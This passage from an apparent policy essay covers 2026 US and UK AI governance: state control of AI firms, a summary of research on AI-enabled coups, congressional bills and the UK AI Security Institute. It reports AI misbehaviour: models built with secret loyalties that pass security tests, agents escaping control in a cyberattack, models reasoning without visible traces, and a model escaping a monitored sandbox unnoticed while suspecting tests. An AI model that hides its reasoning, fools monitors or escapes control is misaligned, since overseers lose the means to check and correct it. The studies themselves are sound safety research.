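The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The description fits because a developer that has seen the government shut off a competitor's best product will hesitate to refuse a government request.

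### Who can learn, contest and reverse

The control argument depends on whether an institution that takes power is less accountable than the company it takes power from. The table assesses accountability with three questions: can outsiders learn of a decision, can they contest it before someone independent, and can anyone reverse it? It covers three decisions by the US executive branch and two by Anthropic's leaders.

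| Decision | Who could learn of it | Who could contest it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's two designations | The public, within days | Anthropic, in court, but only afterwards | Courts, which struck down one and upheld the other |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public, because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the letter | Anthropic and other affected companies, in court | Courts in principle; Commerce did so after 18 days |
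| Secret framework for new models | Officials and, presumably, the developers taking part | Almost nobody, since outsiders can't read it | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos in April | The public, in outline | Nobody with a formal right to appeal | Anthropic, until the government stepped in |
| Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone | The public | Nobody with a formal right to appeal | Anthropic |

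The government was most accountable in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could sue, officials had to hand over their records, and an independent judge ruled against them. The details of the Defense Production Act threat are public largely because Anthropic described the meeting in a sworn statement. Decisions inside a company seldom leave a comparable public record unless someone sues, as Musk did with OpenAI.

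The June order was harder to contest than it appears from the table. The Pentagon case was still open more than eight months after the designation, whereas Commerce ended its controls in 18 days. A government can therefore impose short bans repeatedly without a court ever deciding whether they are legal. Anthropic also had reasons to negotiate instead of suing, because its most valuable product was offline, it was about to sell shares to the public, and it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

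Under the secret framework, the executive is less accountable than Anthropic in one important respect. Anthropic published its decision to stop promising unilateral pauses, so critics could read its reasons and object, but outsiders cannot read the framework's rules. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a powerful new model before an election. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but he worries that nobody would find out if it did.

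Companies do poorly on the other two parts. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to its chosen partners, a hospital or foreign government left off the list could not appeal the decision. Anthropic's directors can dismiss its chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed its own in 2023, he was reinstated within days. Congress can at least overrule the executive branch, and voters can eventually replace the people who run it.

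### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most extreme version of the control argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. The authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

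- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, which would pass security tests and act on those loyalties later.
- A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could gain such an advantage in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion that nobody could resist it.

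They recommend that developers forbid the use of AI for coups, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. They also recommend that governments oversee the developers closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The Pentagon dispute is relevant to the first two routes. Coups are illegal, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully rules them out in theory. But in a crisis, the people giving the orders would also be the first to decide what was lawful. A model trained to accept anything its operator called lawful would obey them, even when a soldier might refuse. Anthropic's two limits served a similar purpose to a soldier's refusal. But a company that can train a model to refuse orders can also train it to serve the company secretly, so the Pentagon had some reason to care what Anthropic had trained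 Claude to do. Independent audits would address both fears better than trusting either side.

The June framework is closer to the third route. The government now helps decide, in private, which institutions get the best hacking tools first. This is far from a coup, and defenders of hospitals and power grids do need early access. The danger would grow if the models became more capable or the head start got longer.

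One objection to the coup scenario is that AI cannot yet replace an army or a civil service, and Anthropic's case rested partly on Claude being too unreliable for combat. This suggests there is time to prepare, though rules are easier to agree on before anyone stands to gain from breaking them. A second objection is that a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably obeys, so the scenario matters most to people who expect alignment to succeed.

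Competition between suppliers also offers some protection, since no single developer controls all the AI a government uses. That protection is much weaker if only one supplier ever refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns.

The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. Wider access to the most capable models makes theft and misuse easier. Models that refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones by mistake, which would give their makers some of the veto over military operations that Hegseth complained about.

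### The case for state control

People who want the state in charge argue on democratic grounds that voters did not choose technology executives, as Hegseth did against Anthropic. Amodei may have better judgement about surveillance than the defence secretary, but citizens cannot vote him out if he judges badly. An American who wanted Claude to guide autonomous weapons had no more say in Anthropic's policy than one who opposed it.

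Some alignment researchers also argue that state control could make AGI safer. Each extra developer increases the chance that someone will deploy AGI recklessly or use it maliciously, and a state could reduce the number of developers. Governments are under less pressure than companies to make a quick profit, so they might wait longer for alignment to succeed. Two dominant states could also agree to stop AGI from spreading, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The same researchers concede that states would probably be more hostile rivals than companies, which could cancel out the benefit.

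In Gan's model, merging or closing labs would reduce the risk only if fewer than four were left. The US government has not removed any labs. Anthropic's valuation reportedly passed $900 billion after the Pentagon banned the company, and OpenAI gained a military contract.

The withdrawal may have helped foreign developers. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Customers can run downloadable Chinese models on their own machines, where the US government cannot switch them off. In June, at a summit lunch with Trump present, President Emmanuel Macron of France had warned that an American off switch would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

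In March 2026, soon after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. He favoured a close partnership between governments and companies instead. He was answering critics of the Pentagon contract, and the remark committed him to nothing, but it shows that the chief executive of a leading developer regards nationalization as a respectable idea.

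The government may also be able to control AI companies without formally nationalizing them. Some in the alignment field had predicted in early 2025 that officials could begin with informal requests and rely on existing export laws if a company resisted. The Commerce Department did much the same in June, and obtained early access, staff time and computing power without buying a stake or asking Congress for a new law. The companies go on competing under this kind of control, so it lacks the main attraction of a national project. It also lacks the safeguards that a law creating such a project could include, such as an independent board with the power to stop training.

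### The effect on alignment work

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the withdrawal, it set up round-the-clock monitoring for reports of serious jailbreaks and began drafting a common scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Government testers gained more time with new models. Most of this work is meant to stop people from using AI for hacking, and it does much less to detect a model that has goals of its own. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

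Giving outside testers access to models may help alignment research indirectly, because an agency that already has a model before its release could also test it for deception if asked. But the June order directs the NSA's classified test only at hacking ability, and it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The order of 12 June also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, with no exception for those who studied the models' safety.

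The appeals court's ruling could do more lasting damage. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the most common alignment techniques, and the majority held that it can make a company a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon objects to the refusals. Developers who want military contracts now have a reason to train fewer limits into their models or to let officials remove them. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Several outside groups had told Lin that the blacklisting was already discouraging open discussion of AI safety.

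OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Neither event stopped the companies from training new models, so the effect on when AGI arrives was probably negligible.

### Warnings or capabilities

Mythos's hacking skills did far more to bring about the June order than any warning about AGI did. Officials could see software flaws that the model had found, and the Amazon report gave them a specific case to act on. Anthropic publicised those skills itself, so the warning and the demonstration came together. If it had kept quiet, officials would probably have learned the same thing within months from another company's model or from an attack.

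The Pentagon wanted Claude because it was useful. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened the company. No one had to persuade him that AGI was coming, and he treated Claude as military equipment from an uncooperative supplier. The premise of the control argument is that a state will seize control once it comes to believe in AGI. In 2026 the US government took a good deal of control without showing any such belief, so researchers could not have prevented it by avoiding politicians.

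Warnings did matter in another way. Anthropic set the two limits because it was concerned about the dangers of AI, and Hegseth mocked that concern when he announced the ban. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about frontier AI's threat to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

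## How US politicians responded in autumn 2026

According to the acceleration argument, politicians who hear a warning about AGI grasp how powerful it would be but overlook the danger to whoever builds it. Within a few days in September 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies publicly told the president and Congress about both the power and the danger, so that autumn is a fairly direct test of the argument.

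Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, spoke out first. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly and said that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman and Musk agreed. Amodei cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

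### What Trump said

President Trump answered the next day and kept returning to the subject until late November. From 29 September, he used "super intelligence" in the government's broad sense.

| Date and occasion | On winning | On danger |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September, to reporters in Ireland | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | The warnings are exaggerated, though "we can put guardrails" |
| 14 September, on social media | The US leads China and will go on leading | AI destroying humanity is a "HOAX"; a strong and smart president is the only guardrail needed |
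| 29 September, at the White House | "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" | Companies should police themselves |
| 4 October, announcing a task force | America must continue to lead the world | The task force will protect Americans' interests |
| 8 November, CBS interview | The US must not end up in "a deep second position" | The risk "can be managed"; "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 19 November, speech to Asia-Pacific leaders | The US is proud to lead the world | AI has "some bad elements" to manage carefully, but the US opposes rules that would stifle it |

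Trump talked about winning every time. He had not moved far by the CBS interview, since he had already allowed for guardrails on 13 September, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) shows. His view of the danger still seems to soften in the interview, and Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented it that way. The friendlier tone may be political. Republicans had just lost both chambers of Congress, and Trump said he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

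Trump had heard about the danger of AI from three of the best-known people in the industry and did not believe them. This makes him unlike Karnofsky's imagined friend, who grasps the power of AI but never quite considers the danger. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance found the companies' pleas for regulation "a bit weird", and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that the companies were afraid of being sued. Executives who profit from AI are easy to suspect whichever way they argue. A clearer account of the risk would not have solved that problem, but someone with no financial interest in AI might have been more persuasive.

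Trump was already in the AI race, so the warnings did not push him into it either. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* recounts that he announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to support AI development, in January 2025, days into his second term.

Trump's remarks about the companies fit the control argument better. On 14 September he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. When CBS asked in November why the risk didn't worry him, he said the Justice Department had told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes the exchange. Trump would not name the executive, so outsiders can't check the story. If it is true, officials frightened a chief executive into changing course without going to court. Either way, Trump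 was asked about losing control of AI and answered by citing the government's power over the people who run AI companies.

News outlets disagree about which kind of regulation Trump opposed when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which was based on White House pool reports, he opposed "robust regulation". According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and the South Korean agency Yonhap, he opposed "globalist regulation". The "globalist" wording would leave more room for strict American laws, but in both versions he also rejected anything that would control or stifle AI. His administration does regulate when a rule hinders China. That same week, it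 moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

Altman had asked the government for help with international coordination in particular. By early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of a page or two. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

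1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

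Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

No part of the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The four layers, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, contain no deadline, penalty or duty to publish. Each company picks its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's directors. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

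The accord is a modest gain for alignment work. It mentions alignment, which the June order on frontier models did not, and an auditor with real access could test a model for deception. But Amodei and Altman had asked for slower development two weeks earlier, and the accord provides for audits without limiting the speed of development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to write a report, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

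The White House has published little about the Super Intelligence Force. One promising idea in press accounts of its charter, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises, is that the force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. The force will also study the harm that excessive regulation might do.

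The force's leaders come from law, finance and defence. One vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who insisted in March that the ban on Anthropic still stood even though a judge had suspended it. Defense Secretary Hegseth is also a member. Clayton, a former head of the stock market regulator, told senators at his confirmation hearing that AI was both an opportunity and a threat. After his appointment he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He seems to understand that AI could be dangerous but still wants to win, much as Kuiken did in 2025.

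### Bills in Congress

Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that Coxon's warning drew calls for new rules from members of Congress who don't often engage with AI policy, and that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the same companies. By early December, members had put forward four major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) describes the fourth, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

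| Proposal | Speed | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No general limit, but the government could block a dangerous model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would wait for approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations |
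| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluators inside the companies | Evaluations, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A ban on systems with listed "precursor" traits |

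In 2024 a congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The most prominent AI bills two years later would all do the opposite and let the government stop a model or a whole line of research. None of them would have the government try to build AGI first, although the acceleration argument would lead us to expect that.

None of these bills is law, and the people who write such bills are the ones who were already most worried. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it passed in January, those parts would not apply until the middle of 2028.

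The approval rules would give the executive branch more power over companies, and their effect would depend heavily on who runs the new regulator. The Commerce Department used export rules to switch off Fable 5 in June, and it could do so more easily with a licensing law. But a statute can set conditions and a route of appeal, and Congress can amend it. The secret framework that developers now operate under offers none of that. All three Commerce bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a lenient federal regulator could not undo California's rules.

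Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. It would target the step that Aschenbrenner expected to set off an intelligence explosion. It might be easier to pass than a ban on superintelligence, because nobody can yet define superintelligence precisely enough for a court.

### Counting the members who talk about AGI

By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, about 7% of Congress) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The count comes from a tracker of public statements run by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that lobbies on the subject and wants the number to rise.

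The number grew from five members to 39 in 40 months, doubling about every 13 months. One campaigner says it doubles every five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period but may describe a recent spurt.

The tracker is good evidence that the subject has not become partisan, because the parties are nearly level. It is much weaker evidence of whether members heard that AGI is powerful or that it is dangerous, because it counts a senator who wants to beat China to AGI the same as one who wants to ban it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an earlier and smaller count, separated the two views. It found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. Sanders and the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Bill Foster were worried about safety, while the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie were concerned only about losing a race to China. The tracker's total could therefore rise while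 Congress grew keener to race. A single remark at a hearing is also weak evidence of how a member would vote.

### What the companies asked for

Lawmakers were hearing from the industry through several channels. Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports replacing state laws with one light national framework, and it campaigns against candidates who favour stricter rules. An early target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

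OpenAI's stated position differed from its president's political spending, so legislators could reasonably wonder which one represented the company. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection", according to Semafor. It is unclear how much the fund influenced the midterms. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), Trump blamed the defeat on weak candidates, the war with Iran and the price of petrol.

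Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic then admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

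The advocates were probably right about the standard of proof, because a model that hides its aims could be dangerous for months before anyone could show a judge that catastrophe was imminent. Involving a court is easier to defend. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to justify the June withdrawal to somebody independent before it took effect. That protection would benefit Anthropic, which had just been subject to the withdrawal, but also any other developer that an administration disliked.

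### How people react to warnings

The best experimental evidence on warnings comes from voters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

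The experiments show that ordinary readers can take in the danger from something as short as a headline, which counts against the premise that people grasp only AGI's power. But the experiments did not test a warning about danger against a message about beating China, which is the comparison that matters in Washington, and a headline in a survey is very different from a classified briefing.

Public worry about AI doesn't necessarily lead to political pressure. In a YouGov poll in June 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% mentioned AI. People feel more strongly about data centres. In an August 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed having them built in their communities.

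The only available evidence on politicians comes from hearings. In June 2025 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, testified about superintelligence before a House committee. The committee's purpose was competition with China, but members still recognized the danger of the technology itself. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any state, including the United States, might lose control of it. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reproduces their remarks.

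At another gathering of lawmakers, Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Beall, who was on the same panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act, according to a report on Rep. Min's office website. Advocates evidently appeal to competition themselves when they think lawmakers will listen, so any members who come away wanting to race may have understood them correctly.

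### Incidents or outreach

Events in 2026 had made the warnings much easier to believe. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects the new proposals to fears, after a run of cyber incidents, that developers were losing control of their models. The Kill Switch Act followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, as the title of a release from Rep. Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, indicates. The Act would let the government intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue. Mascellino traces the accord's clause on hacking to similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Staff at those companies had earlier given Congress warnings similar to Coxon's, with less effect, so the incidents probably account for much of the larger response to his. But he had also given up his career to deliver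 his message, and his posts went viral.

The Hugging Face attack did not persuade Trump, who called the danger a hoax two months later. His tone improved only after an election defeat.

Outreach seems to have mattered most in shaping how members of Congress interpreted the incidents. The June 2025 hearing took place a year before the Hugging Face attack, so some members were already familiar with the idea of losing control of AI when the agents escaped. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February and was sponsoring a ban on superintelligence by the autumn, a bill he is unlikely to have come up with on his own. Without years of such conversations, Congress would probably still have acted on AI in 2026, but it might have treated a swarm of escaped agents purely as a cybersecurity problem, which is how CeSIA found ministers' advisers treating Mythos.

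## Britain: an institute for AI security and a campaign in Parliament

Britain provides the best evidence that a government's interest can help alignment work. Since 2023 it has paid for an institute that tests the most capable models, funds alignment research and publishes what it finds, including bad news, and it has not tried to build AGI itself. A small campaign group, ControlAI, has also briefed well over a hundred British legislators about the risk of extinction, so Britain is a useful place to see what politicians take from such warnings.

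### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted it to give Britain its own AI capability and keep the country competitive. The emphasis changed within two months. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and they discussed risks including existential threats. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by all three executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The government renamed his group the Frontier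 AI Taskforce, and it concentrated on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

That autumn a government paper said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though officials thought such a threat highly unlikely, according to City AM's *No10*. In November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

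Sunak said at the summit that AI might pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. The May statement had made the same comparison, which is better evidence that it influenced him than the fact that it came first. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, but its popularity alone would not have made a prime minister think of nuclear war. Britain would still have had a taskforce without the warnings, because ministers had already announced one, but it might have spent more of the money on a national model.

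Newswav reported that Elon Musk, who attended, posted a cartoon as Sunak began his closing remarks. In it, governments declare AI a potential catastrophe and add "I cannot wait to develop it first". The cartoon illustrates the argument that government interest accelerates AI development, but the institute Sunak founded did not go on to develop a frontier model.

### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the institute's budget at around $80 million a year and its American counterpart's at about $10 million. The institute also pays outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a fund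 that started with £15 million in July 2025.

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists would study the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not judge bias or free speech. He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. Jackson (2025) reported in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that some observers saw the new name as a move away from caution. But Kyle left the question of how AI could undermine human control in the institute's remit, and the institute has kept working on it, although after the nanotechnology case it was reasonable to fear that officials would keep the institute and lose its original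 subject.

Its December 2026 report on monitoring is a good example. Companies increasingly let AI agents work for hours unsupervised, and they use a second model to monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block anything harmful. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had used 25 expert interviews to describe how this oversight might get harder, in *Loss of Oversight*. The institute then measured this in tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

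Monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, so one test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts.

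In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sealed environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that customers get, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The results show what a model can do when asked, but are weak evidence of how often one would do it unprompted. In 96% of runs in one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

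Google and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own models, so the institute did not uncover anything the companies were hiding. But it could use the same tests to compare models from rival developers, and it has no product to sell.

Government testing can also go wrong. In summer 2026 the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access to measure their hacking skills realistically, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. The institute has to elicit dangerous abilities to measure them, and in doing so it made much the same mistake as the companies it tests.

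### Access that others can withdraw

No British law requires a company to submit a model for testing. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute a chance to test it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had been given access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the British until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes both episodes. The institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the break with Anthropic was evidently temporary. But the American government's new influence over AI companies extends to alignment work in London.

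Dependence on access may also make Britain less willing to regulate. In September more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finland-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister quoted in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, thought this was partly because the institute's special access to American models gave the government a motive to keep its policy close to Washington's. He was guessing at the motives of a government he had left, but the incentive he described is real.

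Ministers have promised an AI law since the Bletchley summit. A week after the summit, Science Secretary Michelle Donelan said Britain would eventually legislate but could not spend a year on a bill when new models were due within six months, according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Labour then won the 2024 election on a manifesto promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In early 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration, as Jackson recounts. Britain still had no such law in September 2026, nearly three years after Donelan spoke, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

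### How support for alignment can misfire

A government can also do harm by funding alignment research. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, identify four ways this can happen, which they call the relative progress, false sense of security, dangerous valley and bad principal problems.

"Relative progress" means whether safety or capability gains more. Alignment research can make models more useful and so speed up AI, as it did with ChatGPT. Public money may also replace what companies would have spent on improving their products. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments favour research that reduces risk much more than it increases usefulness, and consider sharing some findings only with people who work on safety. Max Winga of ControlAI believes that safety research almost always makes AI more capable and gives companies a respectable image, and that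 nearly everyone doing it should stop and warn the public instead. This overstates the case against the institute's monitoring research, because showing that an agent can evade its monitor does little to make the agent more capable.

People get a "false sense of security" when they treat a limited test as proof of safety. In September 2026, amid questions about the model Anthropic had withheld, the Cabinet Office said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Astra later stood out for solving hard problems without visible reasoning. The test was worth doing, but the public could not tell what it found just from knowing it had taken place.

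The "dangerous valley" is a less obvious problem, in which better alignment can make the world less safe because the company releasing a model would bear so little of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a company would earn £10 billion by releasing a model, and a disaster would cost the company £100 billion and everyone else £10 trillion. At a 12% risk of disaster, the company expects to lose £12 billion, so it holds the model back. If alignment research halves the risk to 6%, the company expects to lose only £6 billion and releases the model. Everyone else now faces an expected loss of £600 billion, where before they faced none. Guest and colleagues propose a regulator that can block a release. Britain has put public money into alignment research without giving anyone that power, so the problem is serious there.

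The "bad principal" problem is that an obedient model also obeys someone who wants to misuse it, which is why people worry about AI-enabled coups. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping powerful models away from malicious users by limiting computing power and the publication of models. These limits do not help if the malicious user is the developer or the government.

They still expect public support for alignment to be very helpful if governments deal with these problems. Britain's experience mostly supports this, since the institute has told ministers plainly that alignment is unsolved. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, it wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for substantially more capable systems.

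### ControlAI's briefings

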